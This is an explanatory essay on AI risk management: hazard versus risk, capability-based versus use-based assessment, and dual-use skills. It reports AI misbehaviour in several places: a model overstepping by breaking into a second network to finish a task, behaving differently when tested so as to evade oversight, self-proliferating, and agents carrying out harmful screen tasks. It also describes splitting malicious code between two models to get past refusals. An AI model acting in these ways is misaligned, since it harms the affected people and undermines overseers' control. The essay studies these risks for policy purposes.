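# Whether some AI systems will inevitably be dangerous, and what "dangerous" should mean for risk management

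## Hazard, harm and risk: the terms of the dispute

General-purpose AI models are trained programs that can do many different tasks, including some their developers did not plan for. They write software, answer questions about biology and chemistry, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. People who build and regulate these models often say that sufficiently powerful ones will have dangerous capabilities whether or not anyone wants them. Whether that is true depends partly on the technology and partly on what "dangerous" means. Some people use the word for a property of the model. Others mean the likely result of using the model, the danger it adds to what already exists, or a total amount of harm.

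Suppose two companies have identical AI models that can find serious software flaws, the kind that let an outsider take over a hospital's computers. One company keeps its model on machines with no internet connection and lets six of its own engineers use it. The other sells access to anyone with a credit card. The two models could be called equally dangerous because they are identical, or the first could be called less dangerous because strangers cannot reach it. The skill in this example is real. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the research with guidance from over 100 experts, describes AI agents that find previously unknown software flaws, which helps defenders repair them early but may also help attackers.

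### From hazard to risk

Safety engineers deal with this by splitting the question in two. They usually take their terms from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Writers on AI often include damage to society as well. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so the harm need not be likely. A bottle of bleach in a locked cupboard is a hazard. The flaw-finding ability is also a hazard, and it is the same hazard at both companies.

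Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure (the extent to which people or things are within reach of the hazard), on whether some event triggers the harm, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting it. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar scheme to AI, treating risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, where vulnerability concerns how well prepared people are to avoid or reduce the harm. Computer security specialists use "vulnerability" to mean a weakness in software, so "flaw" is the safer word for what the model finds.

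ISO/IEC give no formula for the probability, but made-up numbers can show how its parts combine. In this example, a hostile person has a 1 in 100 chance of getting hold of the offline model in a given year and is practically certain to get hold of the public one. Such a person mounts a serious attack half the time, and defenders fail to stop one attack in five. Multiplying these probabilities gives a yearly chance of harm of 1 in 1,000 for the offline model and 1 in 10 for the public one, so the risk differs by a factor of a hundred even though the hazard is the same.

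A real comparison would be more complicated. The offline model still carries some risk, since a thief could copy it or one of the six engineers could turn against the company. Public access would also allow the people who maintain hospital software to find and fix the flaws before attackers exploit them, which would lower everybody's vulnerability. Bengio and colleagues call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance, and they treat how to steer it towards safety as an open question.

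Safeguards are measures meant to prevent or reduce the harm. ISO/IEC rank them in order of preference. Designing the hazard out comes first, because a protection built into the product tends to keep working. Guards and protective devices come next, though even good ones fail and people get around them. Information for users comes last, because users may not follow it. For the flaw-finding model, designing the hazard out would mean training it so that it never acquires the skill. A filter that refuses requests to attack a named target would be a guard, and a page of rules for customers would be information. The risk that remains after all these measures is the residual risk.

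According to ISO/IEC, that remainder is never zero, and safety does not require it to be. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. The guide discourages using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers take the word as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

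### The case of processed meat

Confusing hazard with risk has had public consequences outside AI. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body, classifies possible causes of cancer by the strength of the evidence, not by how much cancer they cause. It puts processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", along with tobacco smoking and asbestos. Anyone who reads the classes as a ranking of danger will conclude that eating processed meat is about as dangerous as smoking. WHO had to correct this misreading in *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers about the ruling.

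WHO cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about 1 million from tobacco, roughly thirty times as many. The tobacco figure now looks low. *Global cancer burden attributable to tobacco smoking in 2022* attributes 22.4% of cancer deaths to smoking, and *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* (2025) gives a total of 10.4 million cancer deaths for 2023. Together they suggest about 2.3 million deaths a year from smoking, although the two studies use different data. *Global, regional, and national burden of diet high in processed meat* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives a much higher figure for processed meat, about 304,000 deaths in 2019. That figure is not comparable with the tobacco estimates because it includes deaths from heart disease and diabetes as well as colorectal cancer, and heart disease accounts for the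 most deaths of the three.

Annual deaths depend on how many people eat ham and how many smoke, so they reflect both the strength of the hazard and exposure to it. The risks to individuals also differ greatly. Each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*. The 2022 smoking study uses a lower figure, about ninefold for current smokers. The two cancers have different starting rates, so these figures do not convert directly into deaths, but the relative increase in risk is far larger for smoking on either estimate.

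A test showing that an AI model can find exploitable flaws resembles an IARC ruling in that it establishes that a hazard exists, but not how many people are exposed or how well they can defend themselves. But IARC's Group 1 has no minimum severity, whereas a "dangerous capability" in the AI sense is something a model can do that would suffice for, or greatly help with, *severe* harm if somebody misused the model or the model misbehaved. The AI label therefore indicates how severe the harm could be, but very little about how likely it is.

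### Two definitions of risk, and what managers do with them

ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in organizations, defines risk differently from Guide 51. ERA's *Risk*, from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the definition: "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good, bad or both. Under this definition, a company that releases the flaw-finding model faces a risk of a lawsuit and also a risk of unexpectedly high sales, though most people would not call the second a risk. The objectives are the organization's own, so damage to a hospital on another continent counts only to the extent that avoiding it is one of them.

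This is why safety work starts from the other definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) borrows the structure of its process from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, because Guide 51 is concerned with preventing harm. A company that insures itself against lawsuits has dealt with a risk in the ISO 31000 sense, but the hospital's computers are no better protected than before. The paper therefore does not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards*, a general vocabulary for the field, already referred readers to Guide 51 for safety matters in 2002.

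Everyday usage is looser than either standard. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four things that writers call a risk: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences, which is the idea behind expected harm. The entry for *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, includes a note that the French word *risque* can also mean the hazard.

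Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages, which would look roughly like this for the company with the public model. In planning, the company decides what it is assessing, who will use it and how much risk to accept. In identification, it looks for sources of harm and the events they could lead to, such as a criminal asking for a way into a payroll system. In analysis, it estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with the limits it set in planning and decides whether to go ahead. If the risk is too high, the company moves to mitigation, and under Guide 51 the assessor then repeats the process until the risk is tolerable.

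Evaluation is the stage that involves value judgments. The British product safety regulator OPSS defines it as combining the results of an assessment with policy considerations, which can include how the public perceives the risk. Two regulators could therefore agree on the results of an assessment and still reach different decisions.

General-purpose models make the early stages unusually hard because planning normally begins with a product's intended use, and a model that can do almost any office task has too many uses for a short list. Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. People also disagree about when the work should happen. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers concentrate on showing that a finished system is safe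 to release. They point out that in aerospace, confidence rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests as one step among many, and assessment continues until the system is retired. Engineers try to show that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context.

### Models, systems and the routes to harm

That phrase "in a particular context" raises the question of what is being assessed. A model is the trained program, while an AI system is the model together with the tools, permissions, safeguards and users around it. The two companies in the example use identical copies of one model but have quite different systems. Some researchers go further and deny that safety is a property of models at all.

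A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is how it tends to behave. One model might be able to break into a bank but almost never try unless a user asks, while another might try often and fail every time. A test of what a model can do is therefore limited evidence of what it will do, and good behaviour is weak evidence that it lacks a skill. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity to use abilities in ways that fit what people intend and value. Misalignment is the opposite tendency.

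Harm can come about in four ways, and the flaw-finding model could be involved in any of them. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm, as when a criminal uses it to break into a hospital. Guide 51 has a milder term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers any predictable use the supplier did not intend, including use by a child. In an accident, the system fails at its job, for example by writing a faulty repair that crashes the hospital's records. In misalignment, the system works, perhaps very competently, towards an end that neither the developer nor the user intended. It might break into a second network because that was the quickest way to finish a task. Structural harm can occur even when nobody intends harm and the system works properly. If thousands of well-meaning people send in machine-found flaws, the few volunteers who maintain a widely used program may not be able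 to keep up, and everyone who relies on it is worse off.

Published lists divide AI risks differently. Matteucci and colleagues sort them into accidents, misuse and structure. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count both unreliable output and loss of control as malfunctions. It is useful to separate misalignment from accidents because they need different remedies. Greater competence makes accidents rarer but can make a misaligned system more effective. Structural harm is the hardest to attribute to any one system, since it may build up slowly. Kasirzadeh describes a path on which many moderate disruptions weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived.

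### What "inevitably dangerous" can mean

The claim that AI systems are inevitably dangerous can be anything from a truism to an extreme prediction. If it covers all systems and "dangerous" means only that a hazard is present, the claim follows from ISO/IEC's view that all products and systems include hazards, and it applies even to a spam filter. The claim worth disputing is about only some systems. Matteucci and colleagues, for instance, worry little about AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, but are concerned about highly capable systems that plan ahead and act like agents. Even this narrower claim is ambiguous. It may mean that every system of a certain kind will be dangerous, or that at least one such system will be, which is much easier to believe.

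The claim that danger is inevitable can refer to a capability or to actual harm. For example, perhaps any model that is good enough at programming will be able to find flaws in hospital software. Inevitable harm is a stronger claim, because somebody must also gain access to the model, attempt an attack and get past the defences. But a disaster that is unlikely to come from any one system can be likely across many. If each of 1,000 systems has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

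"Inevitably" can mean strictly that no possible design or policy could prevent an outcome, or loosely that the outcome is to be expected unless someone acts. Matteucci and colleagues use the loose sense. They think current research may rapidly lead to dangerous systems "in the absence of deliberate steering", and they propose policies for steering, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. They compare the problem to electricity, where societies can limit carbon emissions by using less power, switching to cleaner sources or capturing the carbon.

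The main arguments in the dispute support different versions of the claim. The argument from dual use is that the skills that make a model valuable also make it dangerous. It concerns the capability of some systems and comes closest to the strict sense of "inevitably", because if repairing a flaw and exploiting it take the same knowledge, no training method can teach a model to do the first without also enabling it to do the second. Arguments about systems that pursue goals concern propensity to cause harm as well as capability, and usually apply only if developers have not found a reliable way to align such systems. The argument from competition is that some company or government will build a dangerous system unless others stop it, even though such a system is avoidable. One dangerous system anywhere is enough for this version of the claim to be true.

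People who locate danger in the use of a model reject the capability reading because they do not consider an ability dangerous if nobody exercises it. Estimates of expected harm, or of how much a model adds to existing risks, are relevant to the harm reading, and they can be low even for a model with an alarming skill. Tests before release mostly address capability, which an assessor can examine before the model has any customers. Company thresholds and laws that rely on such tests therefore also start from capability.

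## Whether danger lies in the model or in its use

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes argued for judging a model by its capabilities. They worried that companies could unintentionally train models with skills in deception, hacking or weapons design. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. An assessor who follows this rule does not estimate how likely misuse is.

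The paper offers some grounds for assuming the worst. Very large-scale harm is hard to cause, and even well-funded terrorist groups that want to cause it often fail. If lack of skill is what holds willing people back, a model that supplies the skill removes a major obstacle. Rules tied to particular uses, such as the list of "high-risk" applications in the draft EU AI Act, could also miss a dangerous model used for a harmless-looking purpose. For example, the model that answers customers' questions for a furniture shop may also be able to write code to break into a bank.

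The authors use "extreme" to mean something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. They also include a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, which is much harder to measure. The harm has to be very large even relative to how widely people use the model. Other safety researchers use a lower threshold. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition of catastrophe that starts at billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths.

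Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities and say the list is incomplete.

| Capability | What a model that has it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in computer systems, write code that exploits them, and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, keep track of what to withhold, and pass for a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and talk them into things they would otherwise refuse to do |
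| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence where many parties compete |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones, including biological ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or adapt existing ones |
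| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and behave differently in each |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, and rent computers to run other AI systems |

Most of the capabilities on the list help someone exert influence or threaten security. A few, such as situational awareness, would mainly help a misaligned system avoid human oversight. The list leaves out many generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although the paper says these could contribute to the same harms. A list that included reading would cover every language model, so it would not help anyone decide which models need special care. The line between dangerous and generally useful capabilities is still blurry. Long-horizon planning is on the list, but a construction firm would also want it in an AI system that schedules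 building work.

A model can count as highly dangerous without having every skill needed to cause harm, because the user can supply a missing skill or get it from hired helpers or another AI system. A company can still release such a model if it has very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

### Phishing, biology and disinformation

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to this kind of assessment in *AI safety is not a model property*. The two Princeton computer scientists argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

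Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models can use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But the text is an ordinary email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. The malicious part is the document, which the model never receives. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including those for marketing.

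In the biology example, a would-be terrorist asks a model how to make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model could help with those steps too, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general. To be certain of never helping a terrorist, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

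Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading material on social media had 50 times the effect of false material. A propagandist could therefore use a perfectly truthful model for disinformation by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading framing afterwards.

In the phishing and disinformation examples, harmless and harmful text can be word for word identical, so no improvement in training would let a model tell them apart from the request alone. The biology example differs because it rests partly on a claim about which steps are hard, and that claim could stop being true if models became good enough at guiding laboratory work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, allow that AI may lower some information barriers but still see materials, equipment and hands-on skill as the places to intervene.

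Giving the model more context might help, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. But the model would need extensive access to users' personal information, which breaks the security principle that a program should have access only to what it needs.

*SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found that they often carried out harmful tasks when only the contents of the screens revealed the harm. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction reduced the rate of harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general-purpose model. Missing context was evidently a large part of the problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, although a malicious user such as a phisher would not add the warning. Two models built specially for computer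 use still carried out the harm 71.6% and 50.7% of the time after the same warning, so the choice of model mattered as well.

### Exceptions and outside defences

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some outputs are bad no matter how people use them, such as child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They originally included sexual images of real people made without consent, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to make models refuse all requests for nudity, because users would lose much less than if models refused to write any emails.

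If a blanket refusal is worthwhile for nude images but not for emails, as this correction implies, then whether to build a defence into the model depends on how much legitimate use the refusal would block. That has to be worked out for each kind of misuse, and for some kinds it will make sense to put the defence there.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work equally well on emails that humans write. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review an account's past requests. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because hundreds of requests reveal much more about the account's owner than a single request does.

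Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results out of a system, but change its purpose. They think it is not worth testing whether someone can misuse a model, because someone always can, so they want testers to find out what new things attackers can do with the best models, such as automating a whole attack from gathering personal details to hiding the traces. This would give defenders time to prepare. They would give the work to outsiders, because a developer may have no way to stop people from using its model for hacking and would rather not know that the model is good for it. Shevlane and colleagues want to measure similar capabilities, but for a different purpose.

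The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the essay mixes important points with incorrect ones. O'Keefe calls safety "sometimes" a model property because it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself. Other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. O'Keefe argues that choosing the right place takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling one out do not help.

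O'Keefe has slightly changed the question from what safety is a property of to where people should act to improve it. This seems right to me as a matter of engineering, because people can make driving safer with brakes in cars and speed limits on roads without settling whether safety is a property of cars.

 

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) supports O'Keefe with a more detailed scheme. It sorts controls into three layers: choosing the training data, altering the trained model, and placing safeguards on its inputs, outputs and actions. Each layer fails in its own way when developers rely on it alone, so the paper recommends using all three together.

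### Four test cases

The two views are easier to compare on cases where they might give different answers.

#### A very capable model under lock

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first gave access only to vetted partners. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI #164* that the partners were meant to fix the world's most important software while there was still time.

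The rule from Shevlane and colleagues gives the right result in this case, since it calls for strong controls and restricting access was one. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is also partly right, because a model that only a few security firms can use poses less risk than the same model on public sale. But an assessor who looked only at the current use, by a few firms fixing software, could conclude that the restriction was unnecessary, even though it was the reason the risk was low.

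Access restrictions can also fail. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor. Even when restrictions work, they don't protect the people who are allowed to use the model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, while its own staff were using the model under monitoring.

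Some security practitioners thought the alarm about Mythos was misplaced. O'Connor and Roccia argue in *Mythos* that people could already do the things that caused alarm, and that the workflow around a model deserves more attention than the model. If they are right, restricting access to the model prevented less harm than it appeared to, because the model posed less marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what already exists).

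#### A weak model running a hospital

Suppose a modest model fills in 2,000 drug orders a day at a hospital. It has none of the nine capabilities, but it gets the dose dangerously wrong in one of every 1,000 orders, or about twice a day. If pharmacists catch 95% of these errors, one reaches a patient about every ten days.

The capability rule does not flag this model. Shevlane and colleagues left out harm from models that do important work incompetently, on the grounds that existing accuracy tests cover it. Even if 1,000 hospitals installed the model and more than 36,000 errors a year reached patients, the rule might still not apply, since the total would be large mainly because so many hospitals used the model. The omission is reasonable in a paper about extreme risks, but a model can therefore pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still be a terrible choice for a hospital.

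Looking at how the model is used gives the right answer here. The same model could suggest lunch menus without hurting anyone, and the pharmacists make a twentyfold difference to the harm without any change to the model. But an assessor learns the error rate on drug orders by testing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it makes sense to study models for a similar problem, people's reliance on flawed legal or medical advice.

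#### Two models that are harmless only when apart

A strong model may refuse to write malicious code, while a weak one will try but lacks the ability. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can divide the work between them. The strong model writes a sound program, and the weak model then edits it to add a security flaw. The largest gain came from pairing Llama 2 70B-chat with Claude 3 Opus, which succeeded 43% of the time, against about 3% or less for either model alone. The strong model was asked only for harmless code, so better refusal training would not have helped.

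*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal proof that testing parts separately cannot rule out danger from combining them. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and reaching a forbidden capability C requires both, so the agents can reach C together but not alone. The proof depends on a step that requires two capabilities at once. If every step led from one capability to one other, anything the pair could reach would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent with that capability could have got there alone.

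Similar trouble can arise with copies of one model. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that models with safety training consistently did worse inside systems of several cooperating agents than on their own. In one such system, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both roles, the harm occurred in about 88% and 93% of cases. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) concludes that safety depends mainly on how designers connect the agents, not on the alignment or size of the models. This understates the role of the models, since the same paper holds that the failures become more pronounced with larger models, and Jones and colleagues found that attackers generally succeeded more often as the models in the pair improved.

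Testing each model by itself therefore gives the wrong result in this case. Shevlane and colleagues partly account for this by noting that other AI systems can supply a missing skill, but an assessor who applied that point would have to consider every model an attacker could get, including models that do not exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the danger comes from the combination. Their advice to put defences at the target also still holds, since those defences work however many models the attacker used.

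#### An open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. People can run it on their own machines, retrain it to remove its refusals and connect it to any tools they like. The developer sees none of this and cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

When millions of people can download a model, assuming that someone will misuse it is close to a prediction. If five million people download it and one in a million intends serious harm, about five of them will be trying to cause it. The capability rule is therefore more useful before release, when the developer can still decide whether to release the model. At that stage, an assessor who wants to judge a particular context of use has either no actual context to examine or thousands of possible ones.

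Open release also removes the ability to monitor requests, an outside defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and count as a notable advantage of closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. Email scanners and checks on laboratory orders still work because they do not depend on which model an attacker used.

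O'Keefe's point is strongest in this case. The only safeguards a developer can ship with every copy are those inside the model, and teaching the model a skill it never learned is harder than removing a refusal. But leaving skills out is also hard, and *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* lists the dual-use nature of knowledge among the unsolved problems.

### Loose talk about hazards

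Much of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, complain that writers on frontier AI use "hazard" inconsistently. Their example is goal misspecification, where developers give a system an objective that does not capture what they want. Safety engineers already recognize this as a hazard, but some AI researchers confine their analysis to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal then becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage or a certain number of deaths, or only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming against its developers.

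Under Guide 51, a badly specified goal is a hazard if it could cause any harm, and the size of that harm is part of the risk estimate. A company may decide to work only on the worst outcomes, but that does not change what counts as a hazard.

Company documents also use "hazard" and "risk" loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the chip maker NVIDIA introduces a list of "potential systemic risks", calls the items "hazards", then describes several of them as risks again. One item, large-scale discrimination, is a harm. In the research literature, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines multi-agent risks as "safety hazards" that emerge when agents interact. Even Feakins and colleagues, who define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, give as an example a model's capabilities in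 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are not events.

### What remains in dispute

A little notation helps to show how much of the argument is about words. Let T be the event that somebody misuses a model or that it acts on a misaligned goal, and let H be severe harm. If the harm can come about only through T, then

P(H) = P(T) × P(H | T),

where P(H | T) is the probability of harm once T has happened. Shevlane and colleagues assume T and ask whether the model could then cause extreme harm. Narayanan and Kapoor care about the whole product, which depends on who uses the model and what stands in their way.

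In the earlier example of two companies with identical flaw-finding models, P(H | T) was 1 in 5 for both and only P(T) differed. The models can therefore be equally dangerous as hazards even though one company runs a hundred times the risk of the other. Guide 51 defines safety in terms of risk, which depends on circumstances. That definition is nearly enough to make the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay true, and the title does not contradict a rule about hazards.

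One remaining disagreement is whether an assessor can identify a dangerous capability without describing the world around the model. The figure of 1 in 5 was the chance that defenders would fail to stop an attack, and it would fall if the hospitals repaired their software, even if the model stayed the same. "Enough for extreme harm" always means enough against some level of defence, and Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that society might prove less resilient than people expect. The capability view works best for skills that would overwhelm any defence likely to exist soon, and works badly for skills like writing emails, which are harmful only as part of somebody's larger plan.

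The two sides disagree more deeply about misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, in which a person has the bad intention and the model lacks the facts to detect it. A misaligned system would have a bad aim of its own, so its tendencies would be part of the danger wherever people used it. *AI as Normal Technology* treats catastrophic misalignment as speculative and again places the primary defence outside the model. Shevlane and colleagues want direct tests of whether a model seeks power or resists shutdown. Which approach is better depends on whether misaligned systems are likely and whether outside defences would work against them.

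Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society, since everyone has to learn, for example, that a realistic video may be fake. They think developers should morally bear some of this burden but see no legal tool to make them.

The last disagreement is about whether to restrict models before they have done any harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology and concluded that its unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that such restrictions burden companies that have not caused the harm, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They point out that security tools far better than any human at finding certain flaws have been free for years, and that defenders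 benefited from them. They concede that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They would use the time gained to strengthen the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which are poorly protected now.

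## Why useful capabilities bring dangerous ones with them

Restricting access to models and strengthening their likely targets would both matter much less if developers could build models that had the useful skills and lacked the dangerous ones. Many researchers doubt that this is possible, because the two sets of skills are largely the same. Their reasoning, the dual-use argument, has four premises:

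1. Developers seek broad competence in science, software and planning.
2. Harmful tasks draw largely on the same skills as useful ones.
3. Training that improves the useful skills therefore improves the harmful ones too.
4. Attempts to remove only the harmful skills are incomplete, reversible or costly.

The conclusion is that sufficiently capable general-purpose models will have dangerous capabilities unless removal succeeds.

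"Sufficiently capable" has to mean good enough at useful work, such as programming. If it meant capable enough to cause severe harm, the conclusion would be true by definition. The conclusion also contains an "unless", so arguing from it to inevitability requires a strong version of premise 4. Premise 3 is only about the direction of change, so a harmful skill could improve for years and still fall far short of what severe harm requires.

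Few people dispute premise 1. Developers train these models on broad collections of text, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that they often offer them to every sector at once through chatbots and programming interfaces. A company could instead sell only a programming assistant. It would then have little to worry about in biology, but it would still have a security problem, because useful and harmful skills are hardest to tell apart in software.

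### Software, biology and persuasion

To fix a program, a programmer has to work out what it does with input that its author never expected. An attacker looking for a way in has to work out the same thing, so a model can become good at finding flaws without being trained in security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks, and that its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. They came as part of a general improvement, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes as a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks.

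After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a serious attack may need several exploits in sequence. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. Anthropic classes the detection of flaws as a skill with frequent benign uses and the development of exploits as a high-risk skill with some benign uses, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card's chapter on cyber risks. Defenders do write exploits, for instance to prove to a sceptical manager that a flaw is real. The overlap between useful and dangerous skills is therefore nearly complete for finding flaws and somewhat smaller for exploiting them.

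Biology has more room to separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones because it depends more on particular facts. A student can learn how cells divide or how vaccines work without reading the specialist literature on dangerous pathogens. The methods still overlap a good deal. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives vaccine research as an example of legitimate work that shares its foundations with harmful work. According to the paper, the overlap carries over into a model because harmless and hazardous texts use the same technical vocabulary. The network's early and middle layers therefore represent them in similar ways, and the two tend to diverge only in the deeper layers. Networks also store more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts share the same parts and changing one can damage another.

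The useful and dangerous forms of persuasion may be the same skill. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A fake charity could use that skill as well as a real one, and its conversation with the donor could be identical, because the two differ in where the money goes. It is less clear how persuasive an AI would have to be to cause severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues list persuasion as a dangerous capability, but raising donations well is a long way from disrupting a country's politics.

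### General ability and hazardous knowledge

If premise 3 is right, models that are better in general should also have more hazardous knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* on 26 chat models, such as Llama-3 70B. They gave each model a general ability score based on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and language. The score was the weighted combination of test results that varied most across models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then compared it with results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers.

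The two rankings were very similar. On a scale where 100% means an identical order, the correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge was 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. The paper reports these as negative numbers because it gives models a higher safety score for knowing less. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, the two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted its hazardous knowledge about equally well. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and if anything were slightly worse.

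These models are old, and the tests overlap. One of the 12 general tests covers medicine, and another has sections on biology and virology, so part of the biology correlation comes from testing similar knowledge twice. Overlap is a weaker explanation for the cybersecurity correlation, which was nearly as high.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and tried to separate hazardous knowledge from the science a person would need to learn first. They gave 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Of these, 304 were about something specifically hazardous, and the other 3,469 covered the ordinary prerequisite science.

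Models scored an average of 3.8 percentage points lower on the hazardous questions than on science in general, and at most 7.3 points lower. General science scores therefore overstated knowledge of hazardous material for 11 of the 12 models (GPT-4o did slightly better on the hazardous questions). But the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.93. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5.5 in first place on the hazardous questions, by a margin too small to mean much. Scientific knowledge also rose over time within every family of models.

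A gap of about four points is small, and it may exist because the hazardous questions were harder, not because they required a different kind of ability. The result is also mostly evidence about chemistry, which accounted for 265 of the 304 questions. Only 39 covered biology, where there is most reason to expect useful and dangerous capabilities to be separable.

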